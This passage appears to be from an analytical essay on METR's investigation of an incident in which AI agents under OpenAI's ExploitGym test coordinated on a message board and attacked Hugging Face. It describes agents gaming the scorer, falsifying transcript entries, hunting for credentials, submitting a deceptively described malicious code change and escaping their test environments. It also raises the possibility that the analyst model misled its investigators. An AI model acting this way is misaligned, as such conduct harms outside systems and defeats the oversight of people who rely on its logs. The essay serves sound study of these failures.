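OpenAI could make some comparisons of this kind. Of the 898 tasks in its own evaluations, 198 (about 22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets could also be more likely to use the board, though this may be partly because they had longer to find it. These findings suggest that hard tasks and long runs led agents to the board, but they don't explain why agents went from there to Hugging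 Face.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside systems while attempting ExploitGym, which is the nearest thing to an experiment on the attack's causes. OpenAI reports that using the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products can cut the rate more than a hundredfold. This is fairly good evidence that the bare test setting was part of the cause. But OpenAI doesn't report whether the models in the new test could read hundreds of messages from other agents urging them on.

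### How much the coordinator mattered

One agent arrived about ten hours after the board began, with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and it then gave out hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that these made up about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while the agent was active, and that their share fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to 5 per cent on 11 July. Agents that took on its work often delegated parts of it. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that came from this agent, either directly or through other agents.

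These figures are evidence against a single mastermind, because about nine in ten assignments came from other agents. They are also evidence against a leaderless crowd. The sample of 30 is small, so the true share of agents downstream of the coordinator could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent.

They also describe the board's work in general, which was mostly about fooling the scorer. METR found that this agent was not a primary coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. The search for credentials seems to have begun with the founder's request, but other agents assigned most of the work once the attack was under way.

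The figures also do not measure how much the outcome depended on the coordinator. METR notes that many agents were already working on these projects, so another might have taken the coordinator's place if it had never appeared. Testing this would require rerunning more than a thousand agents without the coordinator.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because some outside process had ended their runs. By early that morning, all eleven agents that Sol had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone, and activity on the board fell sharply. This came close to being an accidental test of the coordinators' importance, but many ordinary agents had stopped at the same time, and the attack had produced little of use about the scorer. The loss of the coordinators, the loss of the other agents, or the lack of useful results could each explain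 the fall.

### Records that the agents had altered

Because the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, many took an interest in changing them. A classifier found that at least 20 per cent of the agents clearly showed this interest, or about half under looser criteria. Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All the cases the investigators found were small, easily spotted tests. Where agents wrote about their purpose, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

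Most methods for explaining an agent's run assume that the log of its actions is accurate, even if its stated reasons are not. In this case, the agents' reasoning helped to check the log. In one test, the log entry was false, but the agent expressed excitement in its reasoning trace that the falsification had worked. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train models on it. An investigator can't assume that other agents will be as open.

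Seven per cent is a minimum, because the classifier missed at least one case that the investigators knew about, and a perfect falsification would leave no evidence. METR argues that agents are unlikely to have gone straight from crude tests to undetectable ones, so the investigators should have found some partly successful attempts. That seems reasonable, but the argument relies on the same kind of search that missed some of the crude tests.

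OpenAI appears to disagree with METR, which found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had provided. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may be describing different logs, or OpenAI may mean attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which METR also thinks failed. Neither addresses the discrepancy, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

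The timing of events is uncertain too. The transcripts had approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent saw a clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the predictions were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden times had close neighbours and were easier to predict. The worst error was about nine hours, and METR warns that estimates may be hours out where known times are sparse.

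A timing error of a few minutes hardly affects the broad account of 11 July, when hundreds of agents changed course over several hours. But it could reverse a conclusion about which of two agents influenced the other.

### A model that read the other models' transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators couldn't have read them in six days. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, with roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided. The model produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

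They caught several errors. One copy of Sol left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The classifier that sorted messages by project was bad at distinguishing attempts to fool the scorer from attempts to alter logs, so METR merged the two categories. METR expects that other errors remain.

Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another copy of Sol review the episode, and it suggested that the first summary may have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

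METR also considers whether Sol deliberately misled its investigators. Copies of Sol had taken part in the attack, and reading about agents that cooperated against the rules might encourage it to do the same. The investigators noticed no lies, but they aren't confident that they would have.

This affects some findings much more than others. The investigators counted messages largely by matching patterns in the text, which leaves little room for bias. But the motives in the table depend on Sol's judgement, as does the reassuring finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, which a misleading analyst would have most reason to distort. OpenAI also reports little evidence of attempts to get around human reviewers, but it reached that conclusion by reviewing the same kind of material.

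Investigators could make such an analysis more trustworthy by inserting known events into some transcripts and counting how many the model finds, or by giving the same transcripts to a model from another developer. The second check would be limited, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

### OpenAI's control over the inquiry

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR's private report contained over a hundred excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it to publish thirty. METR paraphrased others, and in some cases it wasn't sure what the original meant. OpenAI's feedback also led to changes in emphasis and tone. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

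METR worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and it acknowledges that this worry affected its judgement while it drafted the report and negotiated redactions. It stands by its conclusions and praises OpenAI for answering questions openly and providing more data on request. But OpenAI still holds the transcripts, so nobody else can check whether the scorer was the main motive for 60 per cent of the agents.

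The agreement also excluded several questions that critics have raised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI's report confirms part of this. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using a shared service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Assessing OpenAI's response was outside METR's remit.

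Forlini points out that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt. According to METR's summary, it told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. This shows that the agents had been told the limits, but without the exact wording, outsiders can't test whether a different prompt would have kept the agents within them.

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The same report says that, during training, agents had used improvised message boards since May and rates of related behaviour had risen. The agreement also excluded from METR's inquiry the question of whether the July attack was an exception or part of a pattern.
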